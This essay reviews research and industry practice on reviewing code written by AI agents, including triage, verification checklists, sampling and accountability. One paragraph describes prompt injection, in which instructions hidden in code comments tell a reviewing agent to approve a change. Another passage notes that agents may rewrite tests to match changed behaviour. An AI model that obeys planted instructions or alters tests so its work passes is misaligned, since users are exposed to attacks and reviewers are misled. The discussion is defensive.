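Monperrus supports the claim that people approve agents' code without real scrutiny by citing the 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, published a decade before coding agents were in common use. Newer evidence is mixed. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eyes during review and found that they looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model. Even those who said they hadn't changed their approach tended to give it a quick extra check. This doesn't prove that they found more errors, but one would expect them to spend less time looking if the label made them careless.

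Monperrus also argues that review loses its value as an independent check when an agent writes the code, because the code can contain subtle errors that a person reading a diff won't see. This is a reason to doubt that people can find the errors, but it doesn't show that their review isn't independent. A person is probably less likely than a second agent to share the first agent's blind spots, and can also run the tests.

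A defender of the argument could answer that what reviewers can find doesn't matter if they have no time to look. The evidence on workload supports this when the number of pull requests grows very fast, but the claim that human review doesn't scale is too strong for moderate growth. When pull requests tripled at the firm that He and colleagues studied, the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The typical firm in Chen and Stratton's data, however, absorbed a 36 percent increase by spending more hours on review.

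If overloaded reviewers catch little, a firm has good reason to give them fewer changes to read. Human review may still be useful, and Monperrus seems to agree, since the proposal keeps people for the changes where a mistake would do the most harm. Relying on people for those changes is consistent with finding that overloaded reviewers catch little only if people review well when they have enough time. In that case, the problem is the number of changes rather than human review itself.

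### Which changes are routine

The dispute is therefore mainly about how many changes can safely go through without human review. Monperrus would let agents approve most of them, including bug fixes and refactoring. But the type of change is a poor guide to how well an AI reviewer will do. In CRBugBench, after adjusting for size and other differences, Yang and colleagues found that an agent's odds of finding the bug were about half as high in a bug fix as in a new feature. They suggest that agents focus more on whether the repair works than on what else it breaks. For example, an agent might miss that a repair that removes a double delivery charge also makes telephone orders free.

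Agents also found fewer bugs in changes that were large or mixed several file types. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents can work without human review only on narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm, and that an accountable person should make the final decision on anything consequential. These narrow, low-risk changes are a much smaller category than Monperrus's "vast majority of commits", though the category should grow if recall keeps rising as it did in the first half of 2026.

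An AI reviewer's recall on honest mistakes doesn't predict how well it will catch deliberate attacks. An attacker can hide instructions in a comment or other text in the code, telling the reviewing agent to approve the change or ignore a security hole. Monperrus describes this as a new kind of threat without a complete defence. It matters most where strangers can submit changes, as in many public projects. An attacker also has good reason to make the change look routine, as the one behind the Bitcoin-stealing commit to event-stream did.

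## How much human checking is enough

A bug fix that corrects a spelling mistake on the checkout page needs much less checking than one that could accidentally make telephone orders free. The amount of checking needed depends on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how good the other evidence is that the change is right. In the stopping rule for checking time, the first two factors determine the total harm from a missed error, and good evidence makes it less likely that an error remains.

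### Harm, reversal and evidence

Osmani, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, sorts changes by their "blast radius" (what breaks, and for whom, if the change is wrong) and also asks how long the code will live and how many people will have to understand it. Confusing code causes no trouble in a script that its author deletes a few days later, but in a payment system it can for years slow down every engineer who works on it.

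How much checking is enough also depends on who does it. In *Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise*, Eisele (2026) uses the repair of a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, to argue that seeing a change work isn't enough reason to trust the agent. Whether to trust it also depends on what the user knows about the task, how they could recover from a mistake, and who else relies on the system.

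Restoring the old code undoes only part of the harm. It can't recover money paid to the wrong account or make a customer's address private again after a stranger has seen it. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) expects the speed at which each industry gives up reading code line by line to depend on the cost of undoing failures and of checking work that nobody has read.

Evidence that a change is correct is useful only if it would probably have looked different had the change been wrong. Four hundred passing tests are good evidence about a change to refunds if some of them issue refunds, but almost worthless if they all cover product pages.

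### Three changes at the online shop

| | Throwaway script | Routine change behind good tests | Change to payments or access rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Count the June orders with two delivery charges | Show an estimated delivery date on the order page | Let clients' staff issue refunds |
| Harm if wrong | A wrong figure in one meeting | Confused customers until somebody switches it off | Lost money or leaked records |
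| A person reads | The result and a few of the orders behind it | The description and the tests closely, the rest of the diff quickly | The specification, every changed line and the code that controls access |
| A person reruns | The script, on ten orders with known answers | Usually nothing | Refunds, including attempts that should fail |
| Left to machines | The code itself | Rerunning all tests, a search for ordinary bugs, a gradual release | The same, plus a second AI reviewer and a security scan |

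If an analyst needs a count of double charges only for a meeting that afternoon, nobody has to read the script that produces it. Running the script on ten orders, some charged once and some twice, checks the answer directly and takes less time than reading the code. The script should have read-only access, because a script that can alter the live database may do lasting harm even if it runs only once. If the accounts department starts paying refunds from the script's list of orders, the script becomes part of the payment system and needs the checks in the last column.

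For the delivery-date feature, the reviewer should read the changes to tests first. Osmani warns that an agent may change what the code does and then rewrite a test to expect the new behaviour. If the agent has only added tests, the reviewer can check their expected results and skim the diff to confirm that it touches only the order page. If a wrong date still gets through, some customers will complain and an engineer will switch the feature off.

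This assumes that the tests are good, and the number of tests doesn't show whether they are. Osmani recommends mutation testing, in which a program introduces small faults into the code, such as subtracting two days instead of adding them, and runs the tests after each one. If the tests still pass with 30 of 100 faults, they will probably miss many real ones. The more common measure, coverage, shows which lines ran during the tests but not whether any test would fail if the result were wrong.

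An engineer who knows the payment system should read the refund code. That engineer or a colleague should then try to refund more than the customer paid, refund the same order twice, and refund one client's order while logged in as another. Osmani suggests a similar combination for payments, but only an automatic style check and a glance for a change to a setting. That is too little for some settings. A one-word edit to a settings file made the second Swiss client's invoices depend on the rounding branch.

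Passing tests are especially weak evidence when the rule that matters isn't written down. freeCodeCamp's *how to unblock ai pr review bottleneck handbook* describes a team replacing its login system. An agent built three new endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests) and connected them all to the old system. The tests passed because both systems still held the users' records during the move. The team's technical lead noticed the mistake only on a second reading, and thought the next reviewer would probably have missed it. Only the lead knew the rule that new endpoints had to use the new system, and the timetable for the move was in a six-month-old chat thread. Once somebody writes the rule down, a program can reject any new endpoint that breaks it, so reviewers don't have to remember it.

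### Letting a program sort the changes

A firm with thousands of changes a day can't sort them by hand. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Lunt, 2026) describes a program that decides whether each pull request needs approval from two people, one person or nobody. Some parts of the codebase always need a person. Before the program decides, the agent that wrote the change has run the tests, and a second agent has reviewed the diff without seeing the first agent's conversation. Further AI reviewers then look for bugs and security holes, and any open finding blocks the merge. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents.

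From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. An exact doubling with a 40 percent fall would mean about 1.2 times as many reverts as before. The falling share is encouraging, but rapid growth by itself makes reverts look rarer, and the agents may have improved over the same months. Anthropic also sells the tools the team uses.

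Meta has a similar system called RADAR, which reviews selected changes of low to medium risk and sends riskier ones to people. According to DX's *what are code reviews even for*, RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The merged changes were reverted about a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Most of that difference could come from the selection, since low-risk changes should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. A fair test would randomly assign some of these low-risk changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

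Sorting can also help human reviewers without replacing them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Uber has a tool that estimates the risk of each change and prompts developers to pay more attention to the risky ones. But an early estimate may be wrong. In *SCOPE*, Greiler proposes that teams record how much oversight a change needs and reconsider that decision at every later stage as they learn more.

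### Methods that replace line-by-line reading

Correcting a misunderstanding takes the least work before the code exists. The shop's team could agree on a specification for refunds, including a rule that the refunds on an order may never exceed what the customer paid. Objecting to the design of a finished change used to waste its author's work, but *socialize the plan* (2026) points out that an agent can run again from a corrected plan. Osmani describes a solo developer, Kun Chen, who ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Instead, Chen writes detailed plans and has built an automatic gate that checks the results. An agreed specification records what people want, but it doesn't show that the code does it, and it will omit any rule that everyone in the discussion forgot.

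Old code often has no specification, but an engineer can record what it does in characterisation tests before an agent changes it. For the settlement program, the engineer would run last year's orders through it, store the invoices, and compare them with the new version's invoices for the same orders. This can cover thousands of cases before anybody fully understands the code. Matching invoices show only that the two versions agree on the recorded cases, so a recording without January would miss the yearly settlements. The tests also preserve old faults. If the original program charged twice for delivery, a new version that charges once will fail, and somebody has to decide which behaviour is right.

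An agent's tests of its own code can share its misunderstandings, so tests of new behaviour are more informative when someone else writes them. A person can write the few tests that matter most, or a second agent can write them from the specification without seeing the code. The tests will still repeat any mistake in the specification, and two agents may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

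A bug fix should have at least one test that fails before the change and passes after it, because a test that also passes on the old code does not reproduce the bug. Even a test that does reproduce it covers only one kind of case, so a fix for the double delivery charge needs a separate test with a telephone order.

Some errors appear only in real use. Osmani reports that Anthropic estimated automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so the rest would have needed a later safeguard, such as a staged release. The Claude Code team puts a change behind a switch, lets Anthropic's employees use it first, and then releases it to customers on the newest version before those on the stable one.

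How much a staged release can show depends on how many people use the change and how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault spoils one order in 1,000 and the shop sends 1 percent of its 50,000 daily orders through the new code. The chance that at least one of those 500 orders goes wrong on the first day is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent, and after three days it is 78 percent. Somebody also has to notice the bad order. A fault that occurs only in January won't appear in a June trial of any size.

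Keeping changes small makes most other checks easier, though it proves nothing by itself. Dürschmid's textbook page *Modern Code Review* puts the limit of effective review at 200 to 400 lines, based partly on research from 2006. It also cites a study in which most of the defects that reviewers found were in pull requests of that size. This finding is weaker support for the limit, because it depends on how many defects pull requests of each size contained. When a change is split, a reviewer can also approve every piece without considering whether the pieces work together.

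Finally, an agent can link each claim in its report to a line of code, a log entry or a ticket, so the reviewer can quickly check whether the source supports it. But as with the Swiss rounding branch, accurate links don't show that the conclusion follows or that the report is complete.

### Microsoft's checklist for dead code

Microsoft's *Verification-driven tooling prompts for fast-moving codebases* (2026) describes a project in which several of these checks were missing. An engineer helped a team build a script to find dead code (code that nothing uses any more). A research agent recommended existing tools and commands but didn't address how to check that they would find what the team wanted. The four tools in the finished script examined the code's structure and the links between files but didn't fully analyze data types. They missed unused private members (functions or data that only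 their own part of the program can reach), and the team never corrected the script.

The engineer now thinks the team should have started with a verification checklist, which an agent can draft in four steps:

- collect real examples of dead code, and of code that only looks dead;
- list what the script must not report, such as code that a setting can switch on;
- list the classes of dead code that it must find;
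- write a small test case for each class, with the exact command to run and the expected result.

To test whether the tool finds unused private members, for example, somebody adds an unused private method to the code and runs the tool. If it doesn't report the method, it can't do that part of the job. Testing that the tool leaves needed code alone is just as important, so the checklist includes code that a program loads by a name stored as text, such as the Swiss rounding function.

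A person can read a dozen such test cases much faster than the script, and each one has a definite result. But passing them all would show only that the tools can recognise the examples, not that a particular piece of the shop's code is dead. The checklist also covers only the classes of dead code that somebody thought to include. The original project's working definition of dead code left out unused private members, so a checklist based on it would have missed them too. The engineer proposed the method after the project and didn't report trying it, so there is no evidence yet of how many errors it prevents.

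### Sampling a long report

Suppose an agent surveys a company's old code and produces a report with 1,000 claims. At five minutes each, checking them all would take about 83 hours. Reviewers could instead check 60 claims in five hours, provided that a program, not the agent that wrote the report, picks them at random.

If all 60 turn out to be correct, the report may still contain errors. When a share q of the claims is false, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones is about (1 − q)⁶⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when

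q = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

so if more than about 5 percent of the claims were false, a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper limit. (Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same answer.) A limit of 5 percent still allows about 50 false claims in the report. Lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300 correct claims and 25 hours, while a single false claim among the 60 would raise it to nearly 8 percent.

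The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every false claim. A checker who notices only half of them can rule out error rates above about 10 percent, rather than 5. Agrawal and colleagues' cost model allowed about an hour for the 115 rules in each service, or roughly half a minute per rule, which is probably too little time to notice many errors. If a reviewer instead spent that hour checking 12 rules properly and found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 22 percent. An hour is too short for either approach to give much assurance about a whole service.

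Sampling works for claims that do little harm when they are wrong. Suppose, however, that ten of the 1,000 claims recommend deleting code that handles money. A random sample of 60 has a 54 percent chance of missing all ten. Even if it includes one and that one is correct, the other nine may be false. These claims may also be wrong more often than average, because it is harder for an agent to establish that nothing uses a piece of code than to find out when somebody added it. The reviewer should check all ten and sample the rest.

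To estimate what the report omits, the reviewer has to sample the system it describes, because a sample of the report's claims cannot reveal omissions. For example, the reviewer could pick 20 screens or invoices at random and look for each one's rules in the report.

### Directing attention within a change

Reviewers of a single large change also don't know which lines deserve their time. Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, worked with practitioners to design a tool for this problem. First, 17 people who had reviewed AI-written changes to several files wrote down 64 difficulties and voted on the groups these fell into. Trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". Agents present simple and doubtful code with equal confidence, so reviewers either read everything with the same care or guess where to look.

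Seven of the participants returned to sketch a solution. The design that came out of it has three levels:

- an overview, with diagrams and a guided tour of the reasons for the change;
- a view of each file, with its estimated risk, an AI "judge" that marks possible problems with traffic lights, and limits on what the agent may do;
- a close view of "chunks", the smallest groups of edits that the team could apply without breaking the program or its tests.

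The risk estimate is higher for edits to lines that people have rarely changed. That would draw attention to the Swiss rounding branch, which nobody had edited since 2019, but it might underrate a dangerous edit to a file that changes every week. The judge is itself a language model and can be wrong, so Gullstrand Heander and colleagues recommend presenting its verdicts as probabilities. A green light may also discourage people from reading the code that most needs it.

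They then surveyed practitioners about a prototype. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses as the work of language models, leaving 43. Average ratings for the three levels ranged from 3.50 to 3.91 out of 5, with the chunks rated highest. Of the respondents, 63 percent expected the tool to reduce the overall effort of review, and 52 percent expected it to reduce the effort of judging whether to trust the code. 35 percent had attended an earlier workshop. Respondents saw an animated demonstration but didn't use the tool to review a change, so the study can't show whether it helps people catch more errors. The study does give a fairly detailed account of what reviewers lack when they look at an agent's diff.

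### Whether people should still read most code

Osmani is the best-known defender of relying on constraints around the agent. In *Agentic Code Quality* (August 2026), Osmani argues that agents write too much code for people to read, so most of the checking has to be automatic. The automatic checks, or "quality gates", include tests, security scans and limits on what an agent may change, and people step in when a gate fails. If there are more changes than the gates can handle, a team can add checks, slow the agents down or lower its standards.

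Osmani still reads code, and writes that people can safely skip this only when the stakes are low, as with prototypes and products without users. As the stakes rise, "something has to read the code", whether a person or automatic checks. In September, Osmani added that every change still needs some review and a person who decides to ship it. Osmani helps build a coding agent and acknowledges having an interest in the matter.

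O'Reilly has published different views on this question. It republished Osmani's essay on 15 October 2026 and published Eisele's *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* (2026) the next day. Eisele's article starts from the position that work with agents needs enough specification to make correctness checkable. In an April talk, *Code Is Cheap. Software Isn't* (2026), Eisele advised developers to treat generated code like a pull request from a teammate they don't fully trust yet. Both positions favour caution, but neither requires people to read most code, and Osmani could accept both. Another O'Reilly article, quoted by the Linux journalist Jonathan Corbet, calls code review "an expensive way to do something that may not be all that useful".

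Other writers give stronger reasons for people to keep reading code. Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, replies to Monperrus that when an experienced engineer can't understand a diff, the code is too complex, badly organised or unclear in its purpose. A language model can process the same code without the confusion that the next engineer will feel. Dudycz (2026), in *Make the change easy, then make the easy change*, has never much liked pull requests but defends the review they involve with G. K. Chesterton's rule that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why it is there.

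Laycock (2026), chief technology officer at Thoughtworks, suggests in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* that teams may have been using review to solve the wrong problems. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in which agents do much of the work and people keep the key decisions, but they haven't tested it.

The main disagreement is about errors that nobody foresaw. A gate can stop only what somebody thought to test for, while a reader may notice a problem that no test covers, as the technical lead did with the login system. But that lead nearly missed it, and a person with forty changes to approve probably would have. Constraints are therefore better where a fault would show up quickly and an engineer could undo it, as with much of the code in an ordinary web product. They are a poor substitute for reading where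 the harm is permanent or the rules haven't been written down. Allspaw's point about confusion applies to any code that a team will have to maintain, but the team can get much of that benefit by reading some of its changes carefully.

Osmani also recommends sampling and spot checks, which could show a firm whether its gates are good enough. If the shop merges 400 changes a month without human approval, an engineer could pick 60 at random and review them as thoroughly as they would a change to payments. Finding three with consequential errors would suggest that about 20 of the 400 contain one. The engineer could then look at which gate should have stopped each of the three.

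## How the reviewer's job and responsibility change

A colleague who submitted a change had already decided what problem to solve and asked others for any missing background. If an agent writes the code, that work falls to the engineer who assigned the task, the reviewer, or one person doing both jobs. According to *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), when an agent changes unfamiliar code, developers decide what to ask, supply relevant evidence and respond to the agent's work. The table breaks the job down further, using the fix for the online shop's double delivery charge as an example.

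| Task | Reviewing a colleague's repair | Checking an agent's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Frame the question | The colleague has worked out what is wrong | Ask why some orders carry two charges, and list the kinds of order a repair must cover |
| Supply context | Answer an occasional question | Tell the agent about telephone orders |
| Set the standard of evidence | Rely on the team's habits | Require a test that fails before the repair, and another with a telephone order |
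| Choose what to inspect | Read the diff | Read the tests, then look for other code that uses the checkout charge |
| Steer | Comment, and wait for a revision | Redirect the agent while it works, and correct its instructions |
| Decide | Approve a change that its author understands | Approve, ask for evidence or drop the task, perhaps as the first person to understand the change |
| Answer for the result | Share this with the author | Share it with whoever assigned the task, if that was somebody else |

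Giving an agent the context for a job can take longer than doing the job. An Anthropic engineer called this the "cold start problem." The engineer knows a lot about how the team's code works that Claude doesn't, and would sometimes rather make the change than write it all down.

Reviewers also have to choose what to inspect beyond individual diffs. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) argues that agents' work can drift from a system's intended design, and that reading diffs doesn't reveal this. For example, agents might add the same delivery calculation to five pages over a year. Each change could be correct and pass review, but the next change to delivery prices would need five edits. Somebody has to look at the whole codebase from time to time to notice this kind of duplication.

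### What Anthropic's engineers hand over

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, 53 interviews, and records of Claude Code sessions. Respondents used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking, and others to mean light checking.

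The engineers handed over tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, boring, or so unimportant that code quality didn't matter. They kept design decisions and work that depended on knowing the organisation. One engineer estimated that their work had shifted by at least 70 percent towards reviewing and revising code. The division of work was also changing. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

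Anthropic sells Claude, the respondents volunteered, and their answers weren't anonymous. The best models they had were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so the 20 percent figure is probably out of date. Their reasons for delegating should stay relevant longer, because they depend on how much effort it takes to check the work and how serious a missed error would be, and both matter however good the agent is.

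In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fiona Fung lists the reviews that the Claude Code team still left to people in 2026. Lawyers judge legal risk, specialists review security-sensitive code, and product managers and designers judge whether a feature is good. Lawyers and designers would seldom have reviewed a colleague's diff, so reviewers now include people who may not read code. Fung expects the list to change as models improve.

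### Knowing the business and knowing how to code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each meaningful decision in the transcripts as the user's or Claude's. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

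The model also rated how well each user knew the task. An accountant who had never used Python would rate as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce. Novices reached "verified success" in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4 percent of the time and experts 15 percent. A background in software mattered less, since in sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent.

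These results suggest that knowing the business helps people direct an agent, but they are weak evidence about who can catch its mistakes. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had got what they wanted and there was at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests or a commit. Deleting the Swiss rounding branch would have met that standard. The model also judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so users may have looked more expert when their sessions went smoothly.

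An accountant might well have remembered the second Swiss client that the agent and the engineer both missed. But the accountant would probably not notice that a new refund page lets one client's staff see another client's orders. Reviewing a change to payments therefore requires knowledge of both accounting and software, which may mean two people.

### Who understands, who approves and who repairs

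Responsibility for a change can mean understanding it, having approved it, or having to repair it when it fails. When people wrote the code, the author understood it and was usually the first person called about a fault. When an agent writes the code, an engineer can approve a change that no person understands, and a different engineer may have to repair it months later.

Farrag and Saber (2026) point out in *Where Accountability Lives* that an approval records an action by somebody with the authority to approve, but not what that person understood. They compared the documentation of four coding agents with 18 policy documents from seven providers. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, while its documentation describes a product that can evaluate a change itself and record an approval if the risk falls below a threshold the customer has set. The user is then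 responsible for a check that a program carried out. Farrag and Saber found no record in any of the documented systems that would show whether the user had done the evaluation.

They compare this to a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for cases in which the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. To help prevent such cases, European law requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems have the competence, training and authority to do so. But Farrag and Saber find nothing in that law that classes coding agents as high-risk.

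Their study covers what companies have published, so it can't show who took the blame in real incidents. Things are also easy to miss in so much documentation, and other readers refuted five of the eight claims that something was absent. The point about approvals doesn't depend on those claims, and it applied to silent approvals long before agents. Farrag and Saber cite work on three open-source projects, which found that components whose changes had little reviewer participation had more defects after release.

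### What reviewers ask of the person behind a change

Reviewers seem to want a person they can hold to all three kinds of responsibility. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked its 239 respondents what they require before reviewing an AI-authored change in detail. Two-thirds chose passing tests or other automated checks, 56.9 percent chose a clear description, and 41.8 percent chose evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2 percent said they applied the same criteria whoever the author was. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review, chosen by 64.9 percent, was a vague or generic description that looked AI-written.

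This triage returns some of the work of checking to the person who submitted the change. The paper calls this work "reviewability debt", which a reviewer inherits when a change looks complete but its purpose, testing or ownership is unclear. One respondent objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

AI use also affects how reviewers treat newcomers. Respondents explained more to people who had visibly made an effort. Of the 128 who gave usable answers about effort, 45.3 percent described reviewing work with little visible human input as closer to an audit. If a newcomer seemed to have submitted AI output without examining it, 55.6 percent would ask the newcomer to show that they understood it before starting the review. Only 12.6 percent would close a submission that looked like unmodified AI output. Respondents judged newcomers mostly on how they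 behaved during the review. A professional response to feedback counted heavily for 82.4 percent, and an active GitHub profile for 23.4 percent.

Respondents generally thought stricter treatment was fair if the reason was missing effort rather than the use of AI. In practice, a reviewer has to guess how much effort someone made. A beginner who wrote every line by hand but described it badly could easily face the same suspicion, so asking for an explanation is fairer than rejecting the work immediately. These are survey answers, mostly chosen from a fixed list, so they show what reviewers consider reasonable and may overstate how consistently they act that way.

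The paper recommends attaching a "stewardship trace" to each change to record what the agent generated, what a person revised, which checks ran, what remains uncertain and who will maintain the code. Naming the maintainer is especially useful because an ordinary approval doesn't do this. But an agent could write a convincing trace by itself, so a reviewer may still learn more by asking the submitter a question.

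### Disclosure and ownership rules in open-source projects

Public projects have begun to write such expectations down. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) collected 281 policies on AI contributions by searching the 2,000 most popular active codebases on GitHub and adding 36 well-known projects and organisations.

| Rule | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---|
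| Permit or encourage AI in code | 83.3% |
| Forbid AI in code | 14.9% |
| Require a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Require contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Hold the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbid AI in communication with other people | 27.8% |
| Permit or encourage AI in such communication | 14.6% |

Only 245 of the policies came from the 2,000 popular codebases, and the search found no policy in about seven in eight of those codebases. The rules are also new and still changing. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, maintainers created 84 in 2026 and have already revised about half of the 92.

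Many projects that accept AI-written code still want a person to discuss it, which makes sense if maintainers use the discussion to find out whether anybody understands the change. Projects differ on how much a contributor must understand. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, quotes a rule from the terminal program Ghostty that the person involved must fully understand all the code. Another project, Gemini Voyager, tells contributors in its policy that they needn't understand every line.

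Projects' disclosure rules can contradict each other. RustPython requires a label in each commit that names the agent and its model version. The maintainers of Requests, a Python library, require contributors to remove any label that credits an AI as co-author and "take full ownership of every line". A reviewer also learns from disclosure only that an AI was involved, not whether a person has checked the result.

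A more basic weakness of ownership rules is that a volunteer can stop answering messages the day after the merge. Mastodon's policy makes the human contributor solely responsible for a contribution, but if that person leaves, the maintainers have to repair code they may never have understood. A company can at least assign the repair to an employee, which is one reason to name that employee before the merge.

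### Losing the knowledge that checking depends on

Code archaeology takes time, but it also teaches engineers the system. An engineer who found the telephone-order screen while tracing last year's fault will probably think of it when an agent proposes to remove the checkout charge. If an agent had traced that fault, the engineer might never have heard of the screen. Even when the code an engineer reads turns out to be irrelevant to the problem, an Anthropic employee said, "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". Supervising Claude takes skills that people may lose by relying on it, which Anthropic calls a "paradox of supervision".

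*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes the loss at the level of a team. Technical debt is messy code that makes later changes harder. Storey adds cognitive debt, the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt, the lack of any record of the system's goals, limits and reasons. In the Swiss case, the company has cognitive debt if everyone who knew about the second client has left or forgotten, and intent debt if no ticket or document mentions that client's need for rounding. Intent debt can be permanent, because nobody can write down a reason that everyone has forgotten.

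Storey noticed the problem in a course where students built software products with AI. By the eighth week, one team's simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system fitted together.

One student team illustrates this but doesn't show how common it is, and Storey acknowledges that developers have always had gaps in their understanding. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of practitioners' writing, quotes one who calls cognitive debt "a human problem that AI amplifies". On both views, gaps in understanding can now grow faster, because an agent can add working code before anyone has had to think it through.

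### Experiments on understanding

*More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand code less well when AI helps them write it. The 69 participants were 47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with any AI tools they liked and one without AI. After each task, a language model wrote questions about the code the participant had just produced.

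With AI, the median participant completed 84 percent of the task, compared with 35 percent without it, but the median share of questions answered correctly fell from 100 to 87.5 percent. AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by an estimated 6 or so percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 11, after adjusting for differences such as experience and task. The loss was much larger where AI helped most. On a task of writing tests from scratch, the average score was 55 percent with AI and 93 percent without, though only a dozen students did it.

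For most participants the loss was modest. Someone who can explain seven-eighths of a nearly finished program may know more in total than someone who has finished only a third and can explain all of it. But the nearly finished program also contains more code that its author can't explain, and an error there could go unnoticed.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) found a larger effect when an agent edited the code directly. In the study, 54 students built a website for playing a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent built more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code, even though they had seen diffs and summaries of the agent's edits. Students who pasted in the instructions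 or accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code least.

Both groups then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. Students who had used the agent started from better code but finished with only slightly better results. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. That comparison may exaggerate the harm, because students who reached the same accuracy without an agent were probably more able, and a 12-question background quiz wouldn't fully capture the difference.

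The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is long out of date. A better agent would write better code, but its users would have less reason to look at it, so their understanding might not improve. Neither experiment lasted more than a few hours, so they don't show what happens to engineers who work on the same system for years.

### Asking an agent to explain the code

Many engineers would reply that nobody needs to have this knowledge if an agent can explain the code on request. The Claude Code team's rule is to ask Claude about a change before looking for the person who made it. This helps because that person may have left or forgotten, and an agent can read the whole codebase in minutes. One senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but thought they now got better answers and learned faster.

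*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who go further and knowingly accept code before they can explain it. They hand any faults back to an agent and rely on tests to check the repair. One said, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". This can be sensible for a routine change like the delivery-date feature.

Asking questions works less well when nobody thinks to ask about the danger. A reviewer who has never heard of telephone orders won't ask whether a repair affects them. The answer may also be wrong, and a reviewer needs some knowledge of the system to notice. Storey warns that AI-written explanations can make a team seem to understand what it doesn't, and cites research by Shaw and Nave in which people who accepted AI answers with little scrutiny became more confident even when the AI was wrong.

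An explanation of how code behaves is fairly safe to rely on, because an engineer can test it by running the code. Agents can therefore make up for much of a team's cognitive debt, but not for intent debt if the reasons behind the code were never written down.

### Whether AI-assisted code is harder to maintain

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence against the worry that AI-assisted code is harder to maintain. The experiment had 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned new participants to extend one of the resulting programs without AI. Those who received AI-assisted code took about as long as the others, and the quality of their code was not significantly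 different.

This is good evidence that AI assistance didn't make the code harder for a newcomer to work with. The experiment didn't test the loss of knowledge that Storey describes, because everyone in the second phase was new to the code. In a real team, the person who wrote a program by hand would often be the next to change it, with an advantage that the experiment deliberately removed. Borg and colleagues also ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, and they list cognitive debt as a risk for future research.

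*Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines added by 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 public codebases, and found that developers didn't modify agents' code sooner than people's code in the same codebases. This is evidence against the idea that agents' code is disposable. But code can also survive because developers are afraid to change it, and Storey lists reluctance to change a system as a sign of cognitive debt.

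### What keeping the knowledge would cost

Storey recommends treating understanding as something a team has to deliver, like working code. Developers can take turns explaining code they didn't write, and record the reason for a decision when they make it. A team that no longer understands a feature can have an agent rebuild it with different tests, and learn how it works in the process. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype for making guided routes through a system, which link users' needs and design decisions to the code and its tests. The tool is designed so that people select and explain what goes into a tour, because that effort builds understanding. Some Anthropic engineers take a simpler approach and occasionally solve a problem without Claude, even when they know it could do the job.

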